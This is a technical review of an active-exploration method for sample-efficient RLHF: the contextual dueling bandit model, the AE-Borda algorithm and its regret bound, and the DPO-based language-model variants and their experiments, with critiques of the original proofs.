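# Active exploration for sample-efficient RLHF: the active contextual dueling bandit of Mehta and coauthors

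## What problem does the paper pose, and how does it model it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Human raters see a prompt with two or more responses and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of response they preferred. Each judgement costs money and takes a rater's time. In 2023 developers typically drew the prompts for raters at random from a pool meant to resemble what users would later type. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Das and colleagues (2023) asked whether a learner that picks its own prompts could reach a good policy with fewer judgements. A policy is a rule, such as a language model, that gives a response for every prompt. They stated the question as a bandit problem, a standard type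 of problem about learning through repeated choices, proved a guarantee for an algorithm that solves it, and then adapted the algorithm to language models.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a network trained to predict text. Developers fine-tune it on example answers to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. The SFT model writes several responses to each prompt, and raters compare them. Developers then use the raters' choices to train a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, and it is trained to score the preferred response above the rejected one. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those the raters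 compared.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It relies on a piece of algebra. Write x for the prompt, a for a response, π₀ for the SFT model and β for the strength of the penalty. For any reward function r, the policy π that best trades reward against closeness to π₀ gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β). Solving for the reward gives

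r(x, a) = β log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] + a term that depends only on x.

The extra term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another to the same prompt. A language model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward difference for every pair of responses, and developers can train the model directly until those differences fit the raters' choices. When a rater preferred a to a′, the DPO loss is

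−log ρ( β log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log [π(a′|x) / π₀(a′|x)] ),

where ρ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model gains probability on the preferred response, relative to the SFT model, faster than on the rejected one. DPO merges two training stages into one, but it needs the same raw material, namely comparisons.

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the task. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with about 5,500 human queries, which took a matter of hours. For language models, Mehta and colleagues point to InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in 2022, which used 40 labellers and more than 100,000 examples. The cost of feedback is still a concern. Zhao and Jun (2026) give it as their reason for choosing queries carefully in *Nearly Optimal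 Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, and it also motivates *ActiveDPO*, a selection method from ICLR 2026. The case for careful selection is probably strongest outside general chatbots. In *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, the workshop paper that first set out the model, Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023) observed that a specialised application may not be able to afford feedback on this scale.

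### Bandits, contexts and duels

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions of unknown value and sees the payoff only of the action it took. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing a row of machines learns about each one only by playing it. In a contextual bandit, each choice comes with a situation, called the context, and the best action may depend on the context. In a dueling bandit, the learner takes two actions at once and learns only which one won.

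Yue and colleagues studied dueling bandits in 2012 for settings where comparisons are easy to get and absolute scores have no natural scale. Human feedback on text fits this description, and RLHF collects comparisons because people choose between two responses more reliably than they grade one on a numerical scale. In a language model, the prompt is the context and the response is the action. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, also cast alignment as a contextual dueling bandit, and showed that this model covers the online forms of RLHF and DPO, in which new feedback arrives during training. Mehta and colleagues' version is distinct because the learner picks the context.

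### The formal model

An instance of the problem is a tuple (X, A, f). X is the set of contexts, A is the set of actions, and f(x, a, a′) is the probability that a judge prefers action a to action a′ in context x. The learner knows X and A but not f. It has T rounds, and each round runs as follows:

1. The learner picks a context x from X.
2. It picks two actions, a and a′, from A.
3. It sees one binary answer, which is 1 (the judge preferred a) with probability f(x, a, a′) and 0 otherwise.

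After round T the learner outputs a policy π, which assigns an action π(x) to every context, including all those it never asked about.

If f could be any function at all, the problem might have no solution. Judges could prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and then no action would be best. Mehta and colleagues exclude this by assuming that a hidden reward function r lies behind the comparisons:

f(x, a, a′) = ρ( r(x, a) − r(x, a′) ).

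The link function ρ is an increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. The usual choice is the logistic function, which also appears in the DPO loss. It gives the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. In this model, two actions with equal reward each win half the time. If one action's reward is higher by 1, the judge prefers it about 73% of the time. A lead of 2 raises this to about 88%, and a lead of 5 to more than 99%. The theory also allows other links, such as the cumulative normal curve that Thurstone proposed in 1927.

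At these probabilities, a single comparison reveals little about which action is better. To establish at the usual 95% level that an action with a lead of 1 is better than its rival, a learner would have to repeat the comparison roughly 15 times. For a lead of 0.1, where the better action wins 52.5% of the time, it would need roughly 1,500 repetitions. Close comparisons therefore require many labels, even though choosing the worse action matters little. A learner that cannot tell in advance which comparisons are close may waste much of its labeling budget on them.

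Comparisons also leave part of the reward function undetermined. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no comparison, because the rewards of both responses in a duel rise by the same amount. Duels therefore can't show whether a model's response to one prompt is better, in absolute terms, than its response to another, but they can show how far a response falls short of the best response to the same prompt. The success criterion below requires only that.

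Because the model assumes a single r, it treats lasting disagreement between people as noise in their answers. If 73% of raters firmly prefer one response and the other 27% just as firmly prefer its rival, f is the same as if every rater picked the first response 73% of the time. The method inherits this simplification from the reward model in standard RLHF.

### The worst context or the average one

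Mehta and colleagues judge the final policy by its suboptimality gap, the reward it loses against the best action in the context where it does worst:

SubOpt(π) = max over x of [ max over a of r(x, a) − r(x, π(x)) ].

(Strictly, each maximum is a supremum, since an infinite set may have no largest element.) Mehta and coauthors also use the term "worst-case regret". In bandit theory, regret is the reward lost relative to the best choice. The more familiar criterion is the average loss, which averages the same difference in square brackets over the contexts in which the policy will be used.

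Average loss and the suboptimality gap can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy is perfect on 99% of prompts and has a loss of 5 on the rest, so its average loss is 0.05 and its gap is 5. Another has a loss of 0.5 on every prompt, so its average loss and gap are both 0.5. The first policy is ten times better on average loss but ten times worse on the gap. Under the logistic link, a loss of 5 means that a judge would almost always prefer the best response to the policy's, while at a loss of 0.5 the best response would win about 62% of the time.

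The average seems the right criterion when a developer knows roughly what users will ask and many small improvements can make up for a few bad failures. A general writing assistant with stable traffic might fit that description. The suboptimality gap is preferable when a single bad failure is intolerable, as with medical advice, or when users may seek out prompts that the model handles badly. It also suits a developer who doesn't know which prompts the model will receive, because a policy whose gap is at most 0.1 has an average loss of at most 0.1 under any distribution of prompts. A low average loss does not guarantee a small gap, as the policy with the average loss of 0.05 shows.

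This strength has a drawback: the maximum covers every context in X, however rare or pointless, so a learner that tries to reduce it may use labels on prompts that nobody would ever send. For a language model, X is the set of all possible prompts, and no experiment can search it for the worst one. One can prove theorems about the criterion and measure it in small artificial problems, but experiments with real language models have to measure something else.

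### Choosing the context

In the standard contextual bandit, contexts arrive from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know, and every poor action counts against it. For example, a website choosing which advertisement to show cannot pick its visitors and loses revenue with each bad guess. Mehta and colleagues argued in the workshop paper that collecting labels for RLHF differs in both respects. The developer can show raters any prompt, and a bad response does no harm beyond the price of the label, because only the final policy will serve users. In the active contextual dueling bandit, the learner therefore picks the context as well as the two actions during training, and the suboptimality gap afterwards measures its performance over all contexts.

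If half the prompts in a pool are arithmetic questions and half are requests for poems, the learner may be quite sure after a few dozen comparisons what a good answer to an arithmetic question looks like, but still be unsure about the poems. Random sampling would continue to use half of the labels on arithmetic, while a learner that chooses the context could use nearly all of them on poetry. This helps only if what it learns from the prompts it asked about also applies to similar prompts it did not ask about, so the guarantee for the algorithm, AE-Borda, rests on an assumption that reward varies smoothly across contexts and actions.

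Most parts of this setup had precursors. Char and colleagues (2019) let a learner choose its contexts in a training phase before deployment, but their learner saw numerical rewards rather than comparisons. The workshop paper describes their goal as good performance on average across contexts. The March 2025 version repeats that description but also credits them with the worst-case gap, so its account of the criterion's origin is not quite consistent.

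Xu and colleagues (2020) turned duels back into an ordinary search for one best action by using the Borda function, which gives the probability that an action beats another drawn at random. The name recalls the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its wins over all the others. Mehta and colleagues extended this to the contextual Borda function, the probability that action a is preferred to a uniformly random action in the same context x. If a context has three actions with rewards 0, 1 and 2, their Borda values under the logistic link are about 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, counting an action drawn against itself as an even chance. The link function is increasing, so the action with the highest Borda value always has the highest reward. A learner can therefore look for the best action by estimating Borda values from wins and losses.

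The rule for picking contexts comes from Li and colleagues (2023), who worked on reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. Their learner queries the state where it is least certain of the best action's reward, then tries the action with the highest optimistic estimate. They proved that this reduces the worst-case error of the value estimate at a reasonable rate, in a setting that includes that of Char and colleagues as a special case. Mehta and colleagues extended the approach to problems where the only feedback is which of two actions won.

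### Three versions of the paper

Mehta, Neopane and their coauthors presented the workshop paper in July 2023 at a workshop on preference learning at the ICML machine-learning conference in Honolulu. It contains the formal model, an early form of the algorithm and its bound, and tests on synthetic reward functions, but no experiments with language models. It called the setting the "offline" contextual dueling bandit. This name can be confusing because "offline" in reinforcement learning normally means learning from a fixed dataset with no new queries, whereas the learner in this setting chooses its queries.

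The 2023 version of the full paper followed on 1 December. Yijia Dai and Ilija Bogunovic had joined as authors, and Sen Lin was no longer listed. This version added language-model experiments on three datasets and still used the word "offline".

In March 2025 Mehta and coauthors posted a much revised version under a new title, *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*. Syrine Belakaria, Barbara Engelhardt and Stefano Ermon had joined as coauthors, "active" had replaced "offline" in the name of the problem, and the language-model method and experiments were largely new. This version appeared in October at COLM 2025, a conference on language modelling.

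## How does AE-Borda choose its questions, and what does its regret bound guarantee?

AE-Borda first reduces the problem of comparing pairs of actions to scoring single actions. It then requests each label for the context where the best achievable score is most uncertain.

### From duels to one unknown function

The score is the contextual Borda function f_r(x, a), the probability that a judge prefers action a to a random opponent in context x. It is useful because the learner can measure it. If the learner chooses x and a by any rule and draws the opponent at random, the judge prefers a with probability exactly f_r(x, a). Each answer is a noisy measurement of the Borda value, and the average over many random opponents converges to it. The learner then has to find the maximum of an unknown function from noisy measurements, a problem for which bandit theory already has good tools.

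In exchange, AE-Borda gives up control over the second action. In the workshop paper, Mehta and colleagues called the Borda function "a blunt tool" and conceded that random opponents are somewhat wasteful. How wasteful they are depends on the range of the rewards.

### One round of the algorithm

AE-Borda starts with a small batch of comparisons at random contexts and actions. In every later round it fits the Borda function to all the results so far by kernel ridge regression. A kernel k is a function that scores how similar two context-action pairs are, and the regression predicts the value of an untested pair mainly from results for similar pairs. For a pair z = (x, a), the estimate μ and the uncertainty σ after t comparisons are

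μ_t(z) = k_t(z)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ w_t

σ_t(z)² = k(z, z) − k_t(z)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(z).

Here w_t lists the answers as zeros and ones, k_t(z) lists the similarity of z to each tested pair, K_t holds the similarities among the tested pairs, and λ reduces overfitting to noise. The second formula does not include w_t, so with the kernel fixed, uncertainty depends only on which pairs the learner has tested.

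The learner gives each pair an upper bound μ_t + β_tσ_t and a lower bound μ_t − β_tσ_t, where β_t is large enough that the true values very probably all lie inside. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For each context, it takes the highest upper bound of any action and subtracts the highest lower bound of any action. It picks the context where this difference is largest.
2. In that context, it picks the action with the highest upper bound.
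3. It picks the opponent uniformly at random and records which action the judge prefers.

The difference in step 1 measures the uncertainty in the context's value, meaning the Borda value of its best action. Suppose a prompt has a good answer whose Borda value lies in [0.80, 0.85] and a bad answer whose value lies in [0.05, 0.60]. The bad answer's value is very uncertain, but it cannot exceed the good answer's, so the prompt's value lies between 0.80 and 0.85, a width of only 0.05. Now suppose another prompt has answers with values in [0.40, 0.70] and [0.35, 0.75]. Its value could be anything from 0.40 to 0.75, a width of 0.35, so AE-Borda picks this prompt and tries the answer that might reach 0.75. A learner that chose the widest single interval would have used the label on the first prompt's bad answer, where no result could change the policy.

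At the end, the policy π̂_T assigns to each context the action with the highest lower bound from any round. A high lower bound from an earlier round still counts even if later estimates fluctuate, because with high probability the intervals from all rounds contain the true values simultaneously.

### The theorem and its proof

The bound needs two assumptions. The first is that r and f_r both have a norm of at most B, a known number. The norm measures how large and how wiggly a function is by the standards of the kernel. The second is that there is a constant L₁ such that an action's shortfall in reward is never more than L₁ times its shortfall in Borda value. Mehta and colleagues then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

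SubOpt(π̂_T) ≤ O( (L₁/√T) · (B + Φ_T √log(1/δ)) ).

The O hides a constant factor. The guarantee covers every context at once, including those the learner never queried.

Φ_T is the maximum information gain, the most we can learn about the function from T noisy measurements at the best-chosen points, measured as the mutual information between the measurements and the function's values. For this kind of model it equals ½ log det(I + K/η²), where K is the matrix of similarities among those T points and η² is the noise variance. If the kernel treats distant points as similar, new measurements soon add little to earlier ones, so Φ_T grows slowly.

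The proof first shows that the intervals hold. Because the opponent is random, each answer equals f_r(x, a) plus noise that averages to zero, and a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan gives a β_t for which all the intervals hold in all rounds. By the second assumption, the policy's loss of reward in any context is at most L₁ times its loss in Borda value. That Borda loss is at most the width from step 1 of any round, because the best action's value lies below the highest upper bound and the value of the policy's chosen action lies above the highest lower bound.

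In round t the learner queried the context with the greatest width, so the width at x_t limits the loss everywhere else too. The action a_t had the highest upper bound there, so the width at x_t is at most the length of that action's own interval, 2β_tσ_t(x_t, a_t). The policy's worst loss in Borda value is therefore no more than the smallest of these interval lengths over the T rounds, which in turn is no more than their average. A standard inequality (Cauchy-Schwarz) bounds the average of the σ_t by the square root of the average of their squares, and the squares add up to at most a constant C times Φ_T. The result is

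SubOpt(π̂_T) ≤ 2L₁β_T √(CΦ_T/T).

Since β_T grows like B + √Φ_T, multiplying out gives a term in B√Φ_T and a term in Φ_T. The last line of the published proof has B instead of B√Φ_T. This error doesn't change the rate in T for a fixed B, because Φ_T grows faster than √Φ_T, but it makes the stated bound too small when B is large.

How fast the gap shrinks depends on the kernel. For a linear kernel, Φ_T grows as d log T, where d is the combined dimension of context and action, so the gap shrinks as d log T/√T. Das and colleagues proved a lower bound of order d/√T for linear rewards, which leaves little room for improvement. For the squared-exponential kernel, which suits very smooth functions, the rate is (log T)^(d+1)/√T. Mehta and colleagues point out that both rates match earlier bounds for ordinary and dueling bandits, although their own criterion is stricter.

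Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. With those factors included, going from 10,000 comparisons to 40,000 cuts the linear expression by 42% and the squared-exponential one with d = 2 by only 24%. The latter, (log T)³/√T, does not fall below 1 until T reaches about 24 million. The theorem describes how the error scales, but it is a poor basis for setting a labeling budget.

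### A smooth reward and a smooth Borda function

Regret bounds of this type usually assume a bound only on the norm of r. Mehta and colleagues also need a bound on the norm of f_r, which they acknowledge is hard to derive from the bound on r for a general link function. Instead, they tested the relationship numerically by estimating both norms for 1,000 random reward functions at each of several problem sizes.

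| Context dimensions | Action dimensions | Share of functions where f_r had the smaller norm | Average norm of r minus norm of f_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% | −6.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 89% | 5.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 21.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 21.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 38.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 19.6 |

With at least one context dimension, the Borda function usually had a smaller norm than the reward, so a B large enough for the reward would usually be large enough for the Borda function too. Without contexts, the Borda function had the larger norm in 84% of cases. All the functions came from one random family, so the table is weak evidence about other kinds of rewards.

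The assumption that the Borda function has a finite norm fails for the squared-exponential kernel with a logistic link. Suppose there are two actions and contexts vary continuously. If g(x) is the first action's lead in reward and ρ is the logistic function, the first action's Borda value is 1/4 + ρ(g(x))/2. A function with a finite norm under this kernel must extend to complex inputs without becoming infinite. But the logistic function becomes infinite at some complex numbers, such as πi and −πi, and unless g is constant, it takes at least one of these values at some complex input. The Borda function's norm is therefore infinite, which a numerical estimate from 1,000 points cannot reveal. The practical harm may be small, because functions with finite norms can come very close to the true one. Still, the squared-exponential rate is, strictly speaking, a heuristic for Bradley-Terry judges.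 Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, avoid this problem.

### How much reward a small Borda gap can hide

The constant L₁ depends on the slope of the link function. Mehta and colleagues write that it is enough for the link's Lipschitz constant to be at least 1/L₁. But a Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how steep a function is, and the proof requires a minimum slope. If the link is nearly flat somewhere, two actions can win almost equally often even though their rewards are very different.

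The logistic function is flat at both ends. If rewards span a range R, its slope can fall to 1/(e^R + 2 + e^(−R)), so the safe value of L₁ is about 9.5 at R = 2 and about 150 at R = 5. The error bound is proportional to L₁/√T, so raising R from 2 to 5 multiplies the comparisons needed for the same bound by about 250. Thurstone's normal curve flattens even faster, and its L₁ can reach about 670,000 at R = 5.

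These are worst cases. In a context with three actions whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0, an L₁ of 4.9 is enough, because some random opponents are close to the top action. The worst case arises when nearly all opponents are poor. For example, two good responses with rewards 5 and 4 among many nonsense responses with reward 0 would win about 99.3% and 98.2% of their duels against random opponents. To tell the two apart at the usual 95% level, a learner would need about 730 duels against random opponents for each response, but only about 15 duels between them.

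Two later papers confirm that weak opponents are a real obstacle, not just an artefact of loose proofs. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factor in earlier bounds for online RLHF to the same flat part of the logistic curve. When the second response comes from a weak model, the first wins almost regardless of whether it is the best available. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves a lower bound for a method with a fixed opponent. In its example, three actions have rewards 0, r_max and r_max − 2, and the opponent nearly always plays the action with reward 0. With probability at least 1/64, the learner's policy stays measurably worse than the optimal one for a number of rounds that can grow exponentially with r_max. This result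 concerns a different algorithm, but AE-Borda also draws its opponent from a fixed distribution, and in a large action space that opponent may be just as weak.

Both papers solve the problem by letting the opponent improve. Chen and colleagues periodically replace the model that writes the second response, and Li and Yan compare the current policy with the one from the previous round. Both bounds grow only polynomially with the reward range. Chen and colleagues achieve this by targeting errors in preference probabilities instead of errors in reward. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that later methods have also taken this approach.

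The closest comparison with AE-Borda is *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* by Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), which also uses kernels. In each stage, their algorithm repeatedly picks the pair of actions whose comparison is most uncertain, and at the end it discards every action that is unlikely to be the best. Later duels are therefore between good actions of similar quality, where the logistic curve is steep. Once T is large enough, the total regret grows as √(Φ_T T), with no factor for the flatness of the link. That factor would exceed 22,028 for rewards between −5 and 5. Kayal and colleagues also object that Mehta and colleagues' "strong assumptions about the Borda function" effectively turn the problem into conventional optimization with numerical feedback. That description is fair, and the assumptions on the norm and on L₁ make this conversion possible.

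These newer bounds do not replace AE-Borda's because they apply to different problems. Kayal and colleagues look for one best action with no contexts, and Li and Yan prove their bound without prompts. Chen and colleagues draw prompts from a fixed distribution and measure average loss. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) covers contexts and continuous actions, but its regret, of order √(dT), measures losses accumulated during learning. A learner that picks contexts to reduce the worst-case gap and also picks strong opponents would combine the advantages of both approaches.

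### The kernel used in the experiments

Mehta and colleagues give rates for linear and squared-exponential kernels but ran their synthetic experiments with a Matérn kernel. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, Φ_T grows as T^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) showed that this rate is tight. The Φ_T/√T term in the theorem therefore shrinks as T grows only if d is less than 2ν.

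Mehta and colleagues do not state the smoothness they used. The default in GPyTorch, the software they used, is 2.5. With that value and the experiment's two dimensions, the bound shrinks as T^(−3/14), so halving it takes about 25 times as many comparisons rather than four times as many. In five or more dimensions, it does not shrink at all. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), which they cite for their other rates, gives an older and looser estimate of Φ_T. With that estimate, the bound would not shrink even in two dimensions.

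This weakness probably lies in the analysis rather than the algorithm. Bounds for GP-UCB, a standard method that uses numerical feedback and picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, long had the same problem. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) fixed it in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* by matching the regularization λ to the smoothness of the kernel, which makes the bound on average regret shrink for every Matérn kernel. The same fix would probably work for AE-Borda, because its proof relies on the same kind of confidence interval. In the experiment's setting, the fix would reduce the factor of 25 to about 12, and a rate like that of Kayal and colleagues would reduce it to about 7.

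### The synthetic test

Mehta and colleagues tested AE-Borda on 10 random reward functions, each with a one-dimensional context and action, and simulated the judge with the Bradley-Terry model. Each run began with 25 random comparisons and continued to a total of 500. They compared AE-Borda with two baselines. Uniform-Borda picks contexts and actions at random. UCB-Borda picks contexts at random but, like AE-Borda, chooses the action with the highest upper bound. All three produce their final policy in the same way, so the difference between AE-Borda and UCB-Borda isolates the effect of choosing the context.

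AE-Borda had the lowest regret in both the median and worst contexts. Its queries soon concentrated on actions that could plausibly be the best, and its uncertainty about the contexts' values fell fairly evenly across the range. Its remaining error was not negligible. In the workshop paper's plot, the axis for the worst context has marks from 1 to 3, so AE-Borda probably ended with a loss not far from 1 in some context. At that loss, a judge would prefer the best action to the one chosen about 73% of the time.

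The test supports the idea of choosing contexts more than it supports the theorem. It covered only ten functions, and the implementation differed from the one in the proof by using a Gaussian process classifier instead of ridge regression and adjusting the kernel's settings to the data. Random opponents also worked more easily in this problem, because an action picked at random from a short interval is often a reasonable rival. Text picked uniformly at random would usually be gibberish, as Mehta and colleagues noted in the workshop paper. Their language-model versions draw opponents from other sources, and the guarantee does not cover them.

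## How was the method adapted to language models, and what did the experiments find?

Mehta and colleagues name three obstacles to running AE-Borda on a language model. First, the opponent in each duel would be a random string of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and almost any real sentence would beat it. Second, the learner would have to retrain after every label, but neural networks train efficiently only in batches. Third, language models have no counterpart to the formula for σ, which AE-Borda used to estimate its uncertainty.

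The 2023 version omits the Borda function and works directly with the reward implied by DPO. The 2025 version draws opponents from the SFT model, so a response's Borda value becomes its probability of beating a typical answer from that model. In both versions, the learner estimates uncertainty with dropout, scores a large batch of candidates, and requests labels for the b highest-scoring ones.

### Upper and lower bounds from dropout

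Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units. Developers normally use it during training to keep the network from relying too much on any one unit. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training and running the same input many times, each time with a different random set of units switched off (a mask). The spread of the outputs indicates how uncertain the network's output is. Mehta and colleagues added a single dropout layer near the end of the model, with a 5% dropout rate. Epistemic networks, which use extra layers to represent uncertainty, did about as well in early trials, but dropout needs less memory.

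The bounds follow from the algebra behind DPO. Up to a constant factor and a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is log π(a|x) − log π₀(a|x). The SFT model π₀ is fixed, so all the uncertainty lies in the first part, which is a sum over the tokens of the response. For each token i, the learner computes the mean μ_i and the standard deviation σ_i of the log-probability across the masks. The bounds are

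U(x, a) = Σ_i (μ_i + cσ_i) − log π₀(a|x)

L(x, a) = Σ_i (μ_i − cσ_i) − log π₀(a|x),

with c = 4 in the experiments. The score of a prompt is

α(x) = max over a of U(x, a) − max over a of L(x, a).

This is AE-Borda's rule for picking contexts, with DPO's implied reward in place of the Borda value. The term that depends only on the prompt would appear in both maxima, so it cancels.

The 2023 version's formula for σ_i mistakenly squares and averages the log-probabilities without first subtracting their mean, so it measures how improbable a token is rather than how much the masks disagree about it. If ten masks all give a token a log-probability of −3, the true standard deviation is 0, but the printed formula gives about 3.2. The upper bound on that token's log-probability would be 9.6, although no log-probability can exceed 0. The omission is probably a misprint, because a later check in the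 same paper uses ordinary sample variances. A program that followed the formula literally would favour prompts with long, improbable responses.

Even with the correct formula, the score is biased towards long responses because it adds up the tokens' standard deviations. That sum equals the standard deviation of the whole response's log-probability only if the tokens' log-probabilities all rise and fall together from mask to mask. If they varied independently, a response of 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1 each would have a total standard deviation of 1, but the bounds use 10. The learner could avoid this by computing the log-probability of the whole response under each mask and taking the standard deviation of those totals.

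A further mismatch affects AE-DPO in particular, because its score measures uncertainty about the best response's reward, while a label gives information only about the difference between two responses' rewards. Suppose the implied rewards of a prompt's two responses lie in [0, 2] and [−8, −5]. The score is 2, which may be high enough for the prompt to be selected. But the first response would win more than 99% of duels wherever the true values lie in these ranges, so the learner would gain almost no information from the label. AE-Borda avoids this mismatch because each of its duels directly measures the Borda value.

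### The two algorithms step by step

In the 2025 version, AE-DPO is the offline approach and AE-Borda-DPO is the online one. They differ mainly in where the responses and labels come from.

| Step | AE-DPO | AE-Borda-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Draw candidates | 128 prompts, each with two stored responses | 96 prompts |
| Obtain responses | Take the stored pair | Generate new ones, with opponents from the SFT model |
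| Score each prompt | α over the two stored responses | α over generated responses |
| Select | 32 highest scores | 32 highest scores |
| Label | Reveal the label already in the dataset | Have a judge compare the new responses |
| Update the model | DPO | DPO |

AE-DPO is easy to test on existing data. The experimenter hides the labels of a preference dataset, lets the learner choose which ones to reveal, and compares the result with that of choosing at random. AE-Borda-DPO cannot be tested this way because it generates new responses, which the dataset's raters never judged. Someone has to judge each new pair, which makes the experiments more expensive. They are also closer to the problem the paper addresses, since a developer who already has a labelled dataset has little reason to use only part of it.

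Neither algorithm searches as widely as AE-Borda, which looks for the most uncertain of all contexts. If the scores in a batch follow a normal curve, the top 32 of 128 average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 32 of 96 about 1.1. The learner also computes all the scores before it sees any of the 32 labels, so it may request labels for several nearly identical prompts. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found that selecting samples by naive estimates of uncertainty produces redundant ones.

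### What is left of the proof

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem no longer applies after these changes. The proof relies on confidence intervals for kernel regression, and no comparable result shows that intervals from dropout contain the true reward. The proof also requires the learner to query the context with the greatest width, because only the greatest width limits the loss in every other context. That limit doesn't hold when the learner searches only a random batch. In AE-DPO, the learner also cannot try the action with the highest upper bound, because the dataset fixes both responses.

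The final step of the proof also fails. It requires AE-Borda's intervals to narrow as data accumulate, at a rate that depends on Φ_T. With a fixed dropout rate, the masks keep changing the output no matter how many labels the model has been trained on, so the spread need not shrink towards zero.

One step still holds in AE-Borda-DPO. If the opponent comes from the SFT model whatever the first response is, each label is an unbiased measurement of that response's probability of beating the SFT model. But a fixed opponent can become too weak, as AE-Borda's random opponents can. Duels are close and informative at first, when the policy and the SFT model are nearly the same, and become less so as the policy improves. DPO limits this problem by penalizing the policy for drifting from the SFT model.

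Mehta and colleagues argue that they lost little by giving up the theoretical guarantee, because kernels that approximate neural networks have slow convergence rates anyway. This is fair, because the bound is already weak for rough kernels in a few dimensions. However, it means that only experiments support the two language-model methods.

### The 2023 experiments

The 2023 experiments used Llama-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned it on 40% of each dataset to obtain the SFT model, then continued training with one of four methods: AE-DPO, US-DPO, plain DPO, or more supervised fine-tuning. US-DPO picked the prompts whose responses had the most variable log-probabilities, whether or not the uncertainty concerned the best response. Plain DPO used uniform sampling. They ran each method with three random seeds.

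Each run used 30,000 training samples according to the 2023 text, but 100,000 according to the 2025 version, which describes the same experiments in an appendix. At 32 labels per step, that is about 940 steps or about 3,100. The discrepancy matters because the paper is about saving labels.

Two of the datasets already existed. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset (HH) contains machine-written responses to ordinary requests and to harmful ones, where the assistant should put avoiding harm first. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains Reddit posts in 18 categories with comments that people wrote. For both, GPT-3.5 compared the trained model's answers with the answers that the dataset marks as preferred. (The appendix describes its comparison prompt as one for GPT-4, so it is not certain which model was the judge.)

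AE-DPO had the highest win rate on both datasets late in training, ahead of US-DPO and the methods without active selection. Mehta and colleagues report a gain of over 10% and attribute it to the selection rule, which is based only on uncertainty that could affect the value of the best response. US-DPO is the right comparison for this claim because both methods use dropout and differ only in how they turn uncertainty into a score.

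They also call the results noisy and say they lacked the resources to run many seeds. They ran only three per method. If win rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, two methods would have to differ by more than 11 points to pass the usual 95% test. The reported win rates combine the last four evaluations of each run, which smooths the curves but adds little independent evidence, because the evaluations come from successive states of the same model.

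Selection also took computing time. The shortest and longest runs, in hours, were as follows:

| Dataset | AE-DPO | US-DPO | DPO, uniform sampling | Further supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 44–45 | 79–85 | 10–14 | 4 |
| HH | 18–53 | 31–85 | 10–15 | 3–7 |
| Jeopardy! | 9–12 | 8–12 | 7.5–25 | 2–3 |

The load on the computing clusters varied, so small differences in running time mean little, but on SHP, AE-DPO clearly took three to four times as long as plain DPO. The extra 30 to 35 hours on two GPUs would cost about $130 at $2 per GPU-hour. If each human label cost $1, selection would recover that cost by saving about 130 labels out of 30,000. Computing time is therefore a weak objection to the method where labels are expensive.

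### Learning when not to answer

For the third dataset, which was new, Mehta and colleagues took 217,000 questions from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where a wrong answer loses points, and had GPT-3.5 write a plausible wrong answer to each. The training preferences ranked a correct answer above an empty one and an empty answer above a wrong one. A model that learned these preferences perfectly would abstain exactly when its answer would otherwise be wrong.

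To measure this, they recorded how often each model abstained, then forced it to answer anyway and had GPT-3.5 mark the answer. As they expected, no method taught the model new facts, since learning who the first two US presidents were does not reveal the third. Plain DPO quickly taught the model never to abstain. Only AE-DPO taught the model to abstain more often on questions it would have got wrong, an effect Mehta and colleagues call modest. No model abstained on more than a couple of percent of the questions it would have got right.

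The result is encouraging, but it may not mean that AE-DPO made the model better at identifying questions it would get wrong. Even a model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones can learn how often an answer beats an empty response in its training pairs. Active selection changes the mix of pairs, and a mix in which empty responses win more often would make the model abstain more in general. It would abstain most on the questions where it was least confident, which are also the ones it would most often get wrong. Training plain DPO on a random sample with the same mix of pairs would show whether this explains the difference.

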